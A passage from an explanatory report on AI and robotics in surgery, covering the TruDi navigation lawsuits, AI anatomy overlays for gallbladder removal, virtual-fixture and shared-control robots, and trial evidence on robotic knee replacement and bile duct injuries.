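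Court records show that even Ralph's side was unsure of the cause. Before suing, she asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath, to find out whether to blame the surgeon, the specialist who monitored her nerves during the operation, or the device. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed the order in June 2024 because Ralph had not shown why she needed the answers before suing (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). Her lawyer had told the trial court that, according to Dean's records, Dean "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The lawyer also said that a representative of the monitoring company had indicated that everything seemed to be working properly.

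Both suits were still pending when Reuters published its investigation. Two days later, Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had asked the two sides in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to resolve a dispute about evidence themselves. The description matches Fernihough's case.

### Did the AI cause the errors?

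The device drew roughly nine times as many reports a year after the AI was introduced as before. But Reuters gives no count of operations, and a device that surgeons use more often will produce more reports even if it is no more dangerous.

Injuries rose from one in three years to ten in the next four. If surgeons had used TruDi equally often every year, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If yearly use tripled after 2021, it would happen about a third of the time. TruDi was new in 2018, so growth like that is plausible. Use would have had to grow much faster to explain the whole ninefold rise in reports.

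Other things changed as well. In January 2020, the FDA cleared the second version for skull base surgery, where a position error can do more harm, in addition to the sinus procedures the original system covered. Publicity and recalls can also prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several sometimes describe one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. Across all the AI devices on the FDA's list, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

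There is also a mismatch between the alleged fault and the advertised AI. Most of the alleged injuries involve a wrong instrument position, which comes from registration and tracking. TruSeg and TruPath label anatomy and plan routes. The FDA summaries also give no sign that tracking got worse, with an error in simulated use of 1.1 millimetres for the second version, which predates the AI, and 1.2 for the third, which followed it. (It had been 0.63 for the original system, so the larger change came before the AI.)

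This doesn't rule out an AI error. Suppose the icon is in the right place but the software has drawn the artery 4 millimetres too far to the side. The surgeon sees a safe gap that isn't there, and may later say the system showed the wrong location. A missing alert could do the same damage if the surgeon takes silence to mean that nothing dangerous is near. Ralph's lawyer seems to have been thinking of something like this when he asked who at Acclarent had made sure the software was not guessing at the anatomy of the sinuses.

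Adding AI also means changing the software around it, and a TruDi recall shows that software changes can cause position errors in a working system, whether or not AI is involved. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), Acclarent wrote to customers in September 2023 because the screen showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The notice listed possible harms including leaks of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the skull base. The recall covered 141 units, and Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed new software.

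The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. A registration error is unlikely because it would have shifted every instrument on the screen, and the fault affected only one type. More likely, the software had the wrong measurements for that curette. The recall came after both patients' operations, which involved balloons, so it is evidence that TruDi could show a tip in the wrong place, but not that it did so in either case.

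A recording of the sensor data and the screen would be the best evidence of what happened to Ralph and Fernihough, but one may not exist. The FDA cleared the third version in July 2023, two months after the later operation, and according to the clearance summary, the second version did not support archiving of patient data.

### Checks during the operation

The simplest check is to touch a landmark. The surgeon puts the tip of the instrument on a bony point that the camera shows clearly, then checks whether the icon is on the same point in the scan. This tests registration, tracking and display together and takes a few seconds.

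A landmark check tests accuracy only at the point the surgeon touches. The easiest points to touch are near the front of the nose, close to the markers, where the formula predicts the smallest error. A good match there is weak evidence about accuracy in the sphenoid sinus, so a landmark deep in the nose is better. A corner or ridge also gives more information than a flat wall. If the instrument's tip rests against a flat wall, the surgeon will see an error towards or away from the wall but may miss one along it, because every spot on the wall looks much the same.

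The surgeon also has to repeat the check, because the tracker on the forehead can slip after a perfect match and make every later position wrong. A match with one instrument also doesn't guarantee a match with another. A surgeon who tested the recalled system with only the registration probe could have missed the error with the curette. It is easy to skip the repeat check when the icon seems to be in a sensible place. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

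Mistakes in the AI's labels need a different check, because the tip can match every landmark while the outline of an artery is wrong. Before the operation, the surgeon can compare the coloured outlines with the grey scan underneath, slice by slice. In the third version of TruDi, the surgeon can also correct the outlines by hand, which the summary lists as an improvement on the second. During the operation, the surgeon can't safely check the outline of a carotid artery by touching the artery with an instrument, but a small ultrasound probe that detects flowing blood can help locate it without relying on the scan or the registration.

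## AI overlays that mark anatomy during an operation

An AI overlay works from the live camera picture, whereas navigation relies on an earlier scan. The overlay needs no registration and can follow soft tissue as the surgeon pulls on it. But the camera captures only surfaces, so if a duct lies under fat or scar tissue, the overlay can at most colour the area where experts would expect the duct to be.

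### How an overlay is made

GoNoGoNet, an early model for gallbladder removal, marks a "Go" zone where dissection is safe and a "No-Go" zone where it is dangerous. Madani, Namazi and colleagues (2020) described it in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*. They started with 2,627 still frames from 290 videos, which came from 153 surgeons in 37 countries. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, three expert surgeons outlined the zones on each frame and a fourth reviewed the outlines. The Go zone was the part of the hepatocystic triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder. The No-Go zone was the deepest part of the triangle and the tissue around the main bile duct and the liver's blood vessels.

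A neural network then learned to reproduce the outlines. For each pixel, such a network outputs a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the experts would have put that pixel in the zone. The software colours each pixel whose number is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. It repeats this for each new frame, so the zone moves with the picture.

A pixel's score of 0.6 is a prediction about the experts' drawing, not a 60% chance that cutting there is safe. With a plain coloured zone, the surgeon also can't tell a pixel at 0.51 from one at 0.99.

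If the software is slow, the coloured overlay lags behind moving tissue. The September 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives processing times of 0.179 seconds per image for one gallbladder system and 0.06 for another. Tissue that the surgeon pulls at 20 millimetres a second moves 3.6 millimetres while the first system processes an image and 1.2 millimetres while the second does. The common bile duct is only a few millimetres wide, so the slower system could briefly put the edge of a coloured zone on the wrong side of the duct.

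### What overlap scores measure

Researchers usually score an overlay by comparing it with an expert's outline. If *A* is the set of pixels that the expert marked and *B* is the set that the model marked, the two standard measures are:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both marked zones, divided by the number in at least one of them. Dice, which many papers call the F1 score, is the number of shared pixels divided by the average size of the two zones. Both measures run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and Dice is higher for any partial match.

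Neither measure accounts for where the errors are. Suppose an expert draws a Go zone 20 pixels wide and 10 high, each pixel covers one millimetre, and the common bile duct runs just below the bottom row. Model 1 colours the whole zone plus one extra row below it, over the duct. Model 2 leaves out the top row, which is farthest from the duct, and gets everything else right.

| | Pixels both marked | Pixels either marked | IoU | Dice | Go pixels on the duct |
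|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 200 | 220 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 180 | 200 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0 |

Model 1 scores slightly higher, although it marks a strip of the bile duct as safe to cut. Measuring the distance between the outlines would not distinguish the models either, because each is wrong by one millimetre along one side. Only a measure that treats the duct differently from other tissue, such as the one in the last column, shows which model is dangerous.

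*Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?* (2025) compared scores like these with the opinions of 26 surgeons, who watched overlays on 12 video clips from robotic operations on the oesophagus. The surgeons' ratings most closely matched the scores for overlap and for steadiness over time. But the surgeons also noticed flicker and markings for anatomy that was not there, faults that the scores often did not reflect. Novices rated the overlays more leniently, which is a concern because they are probably the most likely to rely on them.

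### When experts draw different zones

The edge of a safe zone depends partly on how much risk a surgeon accepts, whereas a duct has a physical edge even when it is hard to see. Two experts can therefore agree about the anatomy and still draw different safe zones.

Researchers have to combine the surgeons' drawings into one label. Suppose three surgeons outline a Go zone and one of them leaves out a strip beside the common duct. A majority vote would include the strip, while requiring all three to agree would exclude it. The model learns whichever version the researchers chose, and the surgeon who later uses it can't see that one expert disagreed.

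Experts also differ on structures that do have edges. In one study described in the September 2026 review, experts' outlines of the cystic duct and its artery had an IoU of 70% with each other, and the model reached 65%. A model this close to the level of agreement between experts has little room to improve its score, except by fitting one expert's habits. The review suggests recording genuine uncertainty in the labels as probabilities. The disputed strip would then count as two-thirds safe, and a cautious threshold would leave it uncoloured.

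### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes a zone larger. A larger No-Go zone covers more of the dangerous tissue, but also more tissue that is harmless. Lowering the threshold is riskier for a Go zone, because the overlay may then mark dangerous tissue as safe.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a pixel is dangerous, *M* the cost of missing a danger and *W* the cost of a needless warning. A warning is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when

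*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless warning, the probability threshold for a warning should be 0.05. This assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that surgeons pay attention to every warning, which they probably won't if the No-Go zone covers most of the screen.

In the September 2026 review, for example, one duct detector analysed video of patients given a fluorescent dye that makes bile ducts glow. It found the common bile duct in 465 of the 468 clips that contained it, but also wrongly detected it in 25 of the 31 clips that did not. Its accuracy was still 94% because so few clips lacked the duct.

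The same trade-off appears in a later Go/No-Go model by Protserov and colleagues (2024). *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports that one version covered 82% of the experts' Go zone, but only 48% of the area it marked as Go was inside that zone. Some of the excess may have been harmless tissue that the experts left unmarked, but a surgeon still could not treat the coloured area as safe to cut.

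### GoNoGoNet and the first tests in the operating room

Madani and colleagues tested GoNoGoNet by cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on most of their data and test it on the rest. The average Dice score was 0.70 for Go zones and 0.83 for No-Go zones. According to the September 2026 review, these scores fell to 0.58 and 0.80 in a later external test. The model found only 52% of the Go zone in that test, though missing part of the zone is safer than wrongly marking tissue as part of it. Its accuracy was 92%, but most of the picture lies outside the Go zone, so a model that marked nothing would also be right about most pixels.

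Other models' performance has dropped much more on unfamiliar images. One reached an IoU of 0.96 on a public collection but missed a good deal of anatomy on images from elsewhere. The researchers had split the collection randomly by image, so nearly identical frames from one operation could be in both the training and test sets.

In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) tested whether GoNoGoNet would have marked the places where surgeons went wrong. They ran it on 11 videos of operations with a bile duct injury and 11 videos in which experts judged that surgeons had safely removed an inflamed gallbladder. The share of instrument contacts outside the Go zone was 33.6 percentage points higher in the injury group.

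Of the 11 contacts that caused injuries, four were in the No-Go zone, two were in the Go zone and five were in neither, even though Khalid and colleagues had set the Go threshold as high as possible. A system that warned only about the No-Go zone would have flagged four of them. A system that warned about any contact outside the Go zone would have flagged nine, but it would also have flagged every harmless contact there. In the other two cases, a surgeon who trusted the overlay would have thought the movement that caused the injury was safe.

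The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because the control videos were chosen as examples of safe surgery. The 99% confidence interval of 31.0 to 36.2 points also looks too narrow for 22 operations, since contacts within one operation tend to resemble each other. No surgeon saw the overlay while operating, so the study can't show whether a warning would have changed what anyone did.

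*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a set of models during live surgery. In November 2021, four surgeons in Strasbourg removed three gallbladders while the software analysed a copy of the video signal. Processing about 60 frames a second, it recognized the stage of the operation, the instruments and the anatomy, and assessed the critical view of safety. The researchers did not show the surgeons the output, so that a mistake could not affect the patients.

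The main outcome was the number of malfunctions, and there were none in the three operations. With so few operations, the true malfunction rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Mascagni and colleagues call the predictions high-quality, but they judged this by looking at the overlays and give no overlap scores. Their study showed that a computer in the operating room could keep up with the video, which was an obstacle at the time.

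### What surgeons want and what they use

Other researchers have since shown overlays to surgeons during operations. The September 2026 review describes a Japanese research programme that displayed anatomical landmarks during 10 operations in one study and 20 in another. At least one product, EUREKAα, has approval as a medical device, which Japan granted in April 2024 (Omnicuris, 2026). It highlights loose connective tissue, the soft layer between organs that surgeons often follow when separating them. Highlighting this tissue is a less ambitious task than showing a surgeon which duct to cut.

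Surgeons like the idea of AI that marks anatomy during an operation. For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents, using video from robotic operations on the upper digestive tract. Of five possible functions, anatomy recognition had the highest average score for usefulness (4.57), just ahead of risk detection (4.45). Decision-making guidance (3.51) and recognition of the current surgical step (3.36) scored lowest. Surgeons seem to want help with seeing more than they want advice on what to do. In another survey, *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025), 20 of 55 surgeons named AI navigation or guidance as the new robotic function they wanted most.

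In the survey by Badaloni and colleagues, 79.2% of respondents had never used such tools during an operation, and 83.0% rated their own knowledge of surgical AI as average or lower. Yet 75.5% said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated tool. Whether that confidence is justified depends partly on whether they would notice the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested this with deliberately wrong overlays.

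Surgeons' approval is weak evidence that an overlay is accurate. An early landmark detector in the September 2026 review had an average precision of only 0.07 out of 1 for the cystic duct, but two expert surgeons accepted its markings in 22 of 23 videos.

### Trials with surgeons and patients

Overlays change how surgeons read a video. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, five trainees answered ten questions about where to start cutting. They got 58% right on the original videos and 90% with an overlay marking an "alert zone". Experts had agreed on the correct answers, so the test partly measured whether trainees could read the experts' answer off the screen. In another experiment, described in the September 2026 review, overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and reviewers judged 70% of those changes to be safer. About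 8% of all answers therefore changed without becoming safer.

No gallbladder study has shown that overlays prevent bile duct injuries, and none of the 39 reports on gallbladder models that the review examined in detail showed any other benefit to patients. Of these reports, 24 described only laboratory work or tests on the developers' own data, eight described tests on later operations or at other hospitals, and six described trying a model in the operating room. The remaining report followed a system after three hospitals adopted it and found better scores for the critical view, but it had no comparison group.

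Researchers have run randomized trials in other operations. A Japanese protocol, *Exploring the impact of an artificial intelligence-based intraoperative image navigation system*, describes a trial that assigns patients having part of the bowel removed to surgery with or without an overlay. The main outcome is how long the surgeon takes to recognize the ureter and certain nerves after they appear on the screen, and injuries to these structures are a secondary outcome. *A multicentre randomized controlled trial exploring the clinical usefulness* (Kitaguchi, Kosugi and colleagues, 2025) probably reports the same trial, since its hospitals match the protocol's description. Faster recognition could plausibly reduce injuries, but a surgeon who recognizes a nerve sooner can still damage it.

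The best evidence of benefit to patients comes from a different kind of overlay, a three-dimensional model that shows the surgeon where a hidden tumour lies. In *Artificial Intelligence 3D Augmented Reality–guided Robotic Prostatectomy Versus Cognitive MRI Intervention*, Porpiglia, Checcucci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 133 men having the prostate removed to surgery with this overlay (49) or with ordinary MRI images (84). In both groups, surgeons spared the nerves beside the prostate and took extra tissue from around them to look for cancer.

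| | With overlay | With ordinary MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tissue contained cancer | 52% | 13% |
| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | 22% | 39% |
| Radiotherapy after surgery | 18% | 35% |
| Continent after 12 months | 91% | 71% |

The first row suggests that the overlay helped by directing surgeons to the right place for the extra tissue. But the result for cancer at the edge is fragile, because its *p*-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and one more such case among the 49 men would have raised it to about 0.08. Recurrence and sexual function were similar in the two groups. The trial also provides little evidence about overlays that colour visible tissue in live video, because the prostate overlay has to align a separate model with the organ, as navigation does.

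A randomized trial in Toronto is testing live AI guidance for gallbladder removal. According to University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, 10 surgeons or fellows will each perform five operations, either with two AI models or without them. Surgeons in the AI group can switch between the models or turn them off. Experts who don't know which group a surgeon was in will judge recordings of the operations. Because the trial randomizes only 10 surgeons, one unusually careful surgeon could noticeably shift the result.

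The trial's main outcome is how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety. Fifty operations are far too few to show a difference in bile duct injuries, but they could show whether live guidance helps surgeons achieve this view more often.

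## Robots that restrict or share the surgeon's movements

Navigation systems and overlays show information on a screen and leave every movement to the surgeon. Some robots also act on the tool. A virtual fixture resists or redirects the surgeon's movement, as a ruler guides a pencil. Under blended control, the software adds its own movements to the surgeon's.

### Forbidden regions and guides

Virtual fixtures come in two kinds. A forbidden region is a space the tool should stay out of, such as the area behind the knee where the main artery of the leg runs. A guide favours movement along a path, such as the planned line of a screw.

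On a hand-guided robot, the surgeon and a robotic arm hold the same tool. The software compares the tool's position with the boundary many times a second, and the arm's motors push back once the tool crosses it. A common rule makes the boundary behave like a stiff spring:

push = stiffness × depth past the boundary

If the boundary's stiffness is 20 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes against it with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, moves the tool half a millimetre past it. Designers can allow for this by setting the boundary slightly short of the danger. On a console robot, the surgeon's hands aren't on the tool, so the software can instead leave out any part of a movement that would cross the boundary.

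The robot's control loop has to be fast. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) gives 100 to 1,000 cycles a second as the usual range for robotic control. At those rates, a tool moving at 20 millimetres a second travels 0.2 to 0.02 millimetres per cycle, compared with 2 millimetres between updates of the TruDi screen.

A guide on a hand-guided robot can work by splitting the surgeon's force in two. Let **f** be the force on the handle and **d** an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction. The part of the force along the path is (**f** · **d**)**d**, and the off-path part is whatever remains. The robot then moves the tool at a velocity of

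**v** = *c* × (**f**<sub>along</sub> + *k* × **f**<sub>off</sub>)

Here *c* converts force into speed, and *k* is a scale factor between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the guide resists. Suppose *c* is 2 millimetres a second per newton, and the surgeon pushes with 4 newtons along the path and 3 newtons across it.

| Scale factor *k* | Speed along the path | Speed across the path | Sideways drift over 10 mm of path |
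|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 8 mm/s | 6 mm/s | 7.5 mm |
| 0.3 (soft guide) | 8 mm/s | 1.8 mm/s | 2.3 mm |
| 0 (hard guide) | 8 mm/s | 0 mm/s | 0 mm |

With the soft guide, the tool can still drift off the path, and the rule doesn't bring it back. Designers can fix this by tilting the preferred direction towards the path whenever the tool has strayed. The hard guide allows no drift, which is ideal if the path is right. If the path is wrong, the surgeon can stop or back out but can't steer around the problem without switching the guide off.

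Guidance that is too strong can also make trainees learn less. Battaglia and colleagues describe experiments in which a learner follows an expert's recorded movements and feels a force when straying from them. Looser guidance lets the learner discover other ways of moving. In a 2018 study of a surgical robot, eight novices moved a ring along a rail with help that adapted to their performance, and eight did so without it. The group with help learned faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

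### Blended control

With the guide described above, the tool stays still if the surgeon applies no force. Under blended control, the machine issues its own command, and the tool follows a weighted sum:

tool velocity = *α* × surgeon's command + (1 − *α*) × machine's command

When *α* is 1, this is ordinary teleoperation, and when it is 0, the machine moves alone. At any value below 1, the tool can keep moving after the surgeon's hands have stopped.

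An engineer can fix *α* in advance, the surgeon can change it with a pedal or a setting, or the software can adjust it from moment to moment. The last option is the most flexible and the hardest to predict. Giving the machine more weight whenever its software reports high confidence would be risky, because AI systems can report high confidence even when they are wrong.

The sum works well when the two commands are close, because it smooths out small errors in both, but it can fail badly when they reflect different plans. Suppose an artery lies straight ahead. The surgeon steers 45 degrees to the left of it at 10 millimetres a second, and the machine steers 45 degrees to the right at the same speed. Either route is safe, but with equal weights the sideways parts cancel and the tool moves straight towards the artery at about 7 millimetres a second.

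A surgeon can overpower the machine only by exaggerating the intended movement. To move the tool left at 10 millimetres a second while the machine commands 10 to the right, the surgeon has to command 30 to the left. If the machine's command then drops to zero, the tool speeds up to 15 before the surgeon can react. A safer design would detect a large disagreement and stop, or hand full control to the surgeon.

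Detecting disagreement requires an estimate of what the surgeon is trying to do. Battaglia and colleagues review sensors that could help, including ones that measure electrical activity in the muscles, but they list predicting the surgeon's intent among the open problems. They also note that most surgical robots in or near clinical use are at one of the two ends of the autonomy scale, arguably because such robots are easier to engineer. A robot with no autonomy needs no intelligence, while the designer of a fully autonomous one can leave out the human, who is the least predictable part of the loop. Their search of the literature up to March 2021 found no study of how guidance cues or levels of autonomy affect patients.

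### How a boundary works in joint replacement

Boundaries on the surgeon's movements have become routine in joint replacement. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* reports that surgeons use a robot in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia. The most widely used system is Mako, made by the American company Stryker.

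The patient first has a CT scan of the leg, from which software builds a three-dimensional model of the bones. The software proposes a size and position for the implant, which together determine where the saw has to cut. The surgeon corrects the proposal if necessary and approves it.

In the operating room, the surgeon fixes trackers to the thigh bone and shin bone and touches a series of points on each with a probe, so the software can register the scan to the real bones. The surgeon can bend the knee to feel how tight the ligaments are and adjust the plan before cutting. The arm then lines the saw up with the first planned cut. The surgeon pulls the trigger and moves the saw by hand, while the arm keeps the blade in the plane of that cut and within the edges of the bone. A hip replacement follows the same sequence, except that the main robotic step is shaping the socket and setting the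 cup into it at the planned angle.

The robot in this arrangement therefore differs from TSolution One, which mills the bone itself. *The Choreography of Care*, in the CHI 2026 map, summarizes an ethnographic study of Mako operations, which found that responsibility, timing and coordination were spread across the whole surgical team.

A boundary enforces the plan, including any mistakes in it. If registration has tilted the scan by 2 degrees, the saw makes a clean, flat cut 2 degrees off, and one side of a knee 70 millimetres wide ends up 2.4 millimetres too high. If registration has shifted the scan 3 millimetres towards the back of the knee, the boundary lets the blade go 3 millimetres beyond the bone, towards the artery. Surgeons can ignore a navigation screen they distrust, but if they try to correct a misplaced cut against a boundary, they meet resistance and have to decide whether the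 error is theirs or the computer's.

The surgeon can catch registration errors by checking landmarks before cutting, as in navigation, and by checking the finished cut with a separate instrument. These checks don't catch a bad plan, because the cut will match it.

### Pedicle screws and what accuracy measures

Spine robots mostly use a guide. The arm lines up a tube with the screw's planned path and locks in place, and the surgeon drills through the tube by hand. This is close to a hard guide with *k* at 0, since the surgeon controls the speed and depth but not the direction. The drill can still miss the planned path if its tip slides on sloping bone before it cuts in, or if its pressure pushes the vertebra away from its position in the scan.

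Researchers usually judge the result on a CT scan after the operation by measuring how far each screw has broken through the wall of the pedicle. On a common scale, a breach of less than 2 millimetres is acceptable. This measures only the screw's position, and many patients with a misplaced screw never notice it.

Trials tend to measure geometry, such as screw position, partly because this takes far fewer patients than measuring injuries. If a robot raised the share of acceptable screws from 95% to 98%, and one in 20 of the unacceptable screws injured a nerve, nerve injuries would fall from 2.5 to 1 per 1,000 screws. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1,200 screws for an 80% chance of detecting the better positions, but more than 24,000 for the same chance of detecting the drop in injuries. A trial that shows only better positions doesn't establish whether patients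 are better off.

### More precise knees, similar patients

Knee replacement allows a more direct test, because every patient can report how the knee feels. The RACER-Knee trial, published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, compared Mako with ordinary instruments in 339 patients, with 33 surgeons at 10 British hospitals. According to HealthDay's *Robotic arm assisted TKR offers similar outcome to conventional TKR* (2026), 168 patients had the robotic operation and 171 the conventional one, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew which operation each patient had.

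The robotic operation leaves two extra one-centimetre cuts on the leg. To keep patients from knowing which operation they had, surgeons either made the same cuts on patients in the other group or used a slightly longer main incision for everyone, according to the University of Warwick's *RACER Information for Participants*. Both groups also received the same implant.

The RACER-Knee trial's main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score after 12 months, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when patients are less aware of the artificial joint in daily life. Omnicuris' *RACER-Knee trial robotic vs conventional total knee replacement* (2026) reports averages of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. Pain, walking and the likelihood of another operation were also similar. However, University of Warwick's *RACER-KNEE Trial Results* describes the robot as more precise on X-rays, which is what it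 was designed to be.

The robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more, which made them poor value for the National Health Service over the first year. They were as safe as conventional operations. Stryker paid the extra costs of the robotic surgery but took no part in the analysis.

Edward Davis, one of the two surgeons who led the trial, thinks surgeons need to understand better what the ideal position is for each patient. Errors in the plan could limit the benefit of more precise cutting. Suppose the planned angle is typically 3 degrees away from the best angle for the patient. Hand-cut knees scatter around the plan by 2 degrees, and robot-cut knees by 1. If the two errors are independent, the typical distance from the best angle is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 degrees, by hand and √(3² + 1²), or 3.2 degrees, with the robot. Halving the scatter therefore removes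 only about an eighth of the error. But a knee may tolerate a few degrees either way, in which case a better plan wouldn't help much either.

Other studies are more favourable. UMass Chan Medical School's *Study led by David Ayers finds robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty improves patient* (2026) reports an association between robotic surgery and higher satisfaction after a year. The headline implies that the robot was the cause, but the association could also arise if surgeons who used the robot were more experienced or had healthier patients. *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, a randomized trial of 180 patients by Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, isn't open to that objection, but it tested a different kind of robot and its one-year results are preliminary. RACER-Knee is better evidence on Mako because of its size and its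 masking, which matters when the main outcome is how a knee feels. It can't yet show whether more precisely placed implants last longer, so the researchers will follow the patients for ten years.

### Robotic gallbladder removal and bile duct injury

Joint-replacement robots follow a plan that someone has already checked. In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon usually teleoperates the robot, which has no plan to enforce. Its camera is steadier and its instruments bend like a wrist, which helps the surgeon dissect but doesn't identify the ducts.

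Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, studied 737,908 patients who had their gallbladders removed between 2010 and 2021. All were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The researchers used 60% of the records to model each patient's risk of complications and compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery in the other 40%, which included 10,980 robotic operations. Bile duct injuries serious enough to need surgical reconstruction within a year followed 0.72% of the robotic operations and 0.23% of the keyhole ones, a difference of about one injury per 200 operations.

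Surgeons might choose the robot for harder cases, which would make it look worse than it is. The study's other results suggest that they do. Serious complications were more common with the robot overall (12.3% against 10.6%) but less common with it within each risk group (low, medium and high). This can happen only if the robotic group had a larger share of higher-risk patients.

Mullens and colleagues argue that selection doesn't explain the injuries, because the injury rate was about three times as high with the robot at every level of risk. But the three ratios probably come from a single model that assumed the same relative effect for everyone, in which case they don't test whether the effect differs between easy and difficult operations. The ratios are 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, and their confidence intervals are almost identical to the one for all patients together. Separate estimates, each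 from about a third of the patients, would normally vary more and have wider intervals.

The insurance claims data are also limited because they depend on accurate coding and contain little about how inflamed a gallbladder was. The analysis left out the surgeon's experience, which could matter a great deal. Mullens and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that surgeons need 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery, and that 87% of surgeons had done fewer than ten.

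Two more recent comparisons suggest the opposite. *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (American College of Surgeons, 2026) summarizes a study of 23,513 Mayo Clinic patients that adjusted for disease severity and the surgeon's experience. *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (STITCHES, 2026) describes a comparison of 32,740 hospital patients that adjusted for neither.

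| Study | Injury rate, robotic | Injury rate, keyhole | Injuries counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullens and colleagues, Medicare | 0.72% | 0.23% | Those needing reconstruction within a year |
| American College of Surgeons, Mayo Clinic | 0.65% | 1.02% | Those classified on a standard severity scale |
| STITCHES, Texas | 0.027% | 0.079% | Those recognized during the same hospital stay |

The rates for keyhole surgery differ more than tenfold, mostly because the studies counted different things. The Texas figures are the weakest evidence because they rest on only 20 injuries, of which the rates imply about three followed robotic operations. If the two methods were equally safe, a split at least that favourable to the robot would occur about 5% of the time. The Mayo result is stronger but still uncertain, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.72 percentage points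 in the robot's favour and so barely excludes zero.

Differences in surgeons' experience could explain much of this disagreement. The Mayo study accounted for surgeons' learning curves, but the Medicare study did not. *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) reports that surgeons proficient in both methods had fewer serious complications with the robot, mainly in difficult operations and heavier patients. The 2026 review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reports major duct injury rates of 0.1% or less in recent series by experienced operators. The Medicare result may therefore reflect surgeons still learning to use the robot, rather than a lasting effect of using it.

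Even so, a more dexterous tool did not protect the Medicare patients. The misperception behind most injuries in the 2003 study may explain why, since dexterity does not stop a surgeon from mistaking one duct for another and cutting the wrong one. *Journal review in minimally invasive surgery*, from the surgeons' podcast Behind the Knife, makes the same connection when it introduces an earlier Medicare analysis from the University of Michigan. But none of these comparisons recorded what the surgeons thought they were cutting, so misperception is a likely but unproven explanation.

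### Taylor's case for protective boundaries

A boundary around the common bile duct would address that mistake. Russell Taylor, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, argues for this kind of protection in a 2026 viewpoint accompanying *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*. He believes safe teams of people and robots need a shared awareness of the situation, clear communication of the surgeon's intent, and models of the individual patient that keep the robot's actions within protective boundaries.

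The model of the patient is the hardest part to supply outside bone surgery, because it would have to track soft tissue as the surgeon moves it. Current AI overlays do track soft tissue, but not accurately enough to control a tool. For example, a boundary around GoNoGoNet's No-Go zone would have failed to block seven of the 11 injury-causing contacts in the test by Khalid and colleagues.

The surgeon's intention matters because the operation requires cutting a duct, so the boundary can't keep the scissors away from all of them. But a boundary that opened for whichever duct the surgeon chose would give no protection. If the surgeon has told the system that the next cut is through the cystic duct, the software can hold the scissors back when its model shows a different structure at the scissors. The surgeon would still need a way to override the software, since its model may be wrong, but a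 surgeon who is sure of the anatomy will be tempted to use the override.

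## Robots that carry out surgical steps under supervision

Under supervised autonomy, the robot performs a whole surgical step while the surgeon watches instead of steering it. Much of the surgeon's influence comes before the step begins, through the plan and tissue preparation.

ROBODOC, which first operated on a patient in 1992, milled a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant. The surgeon chose the implant's size and position on a CT scan, exposed the bone, fixed it to the robot and registered the scan to the bone. The robot then milled the shape, which was fully specified in advance, while the surgeon watched, ready to halt it. TSolution One, the bone-milling robot in the FDA count by Lee and colleagues, is ROBODOC's successor.

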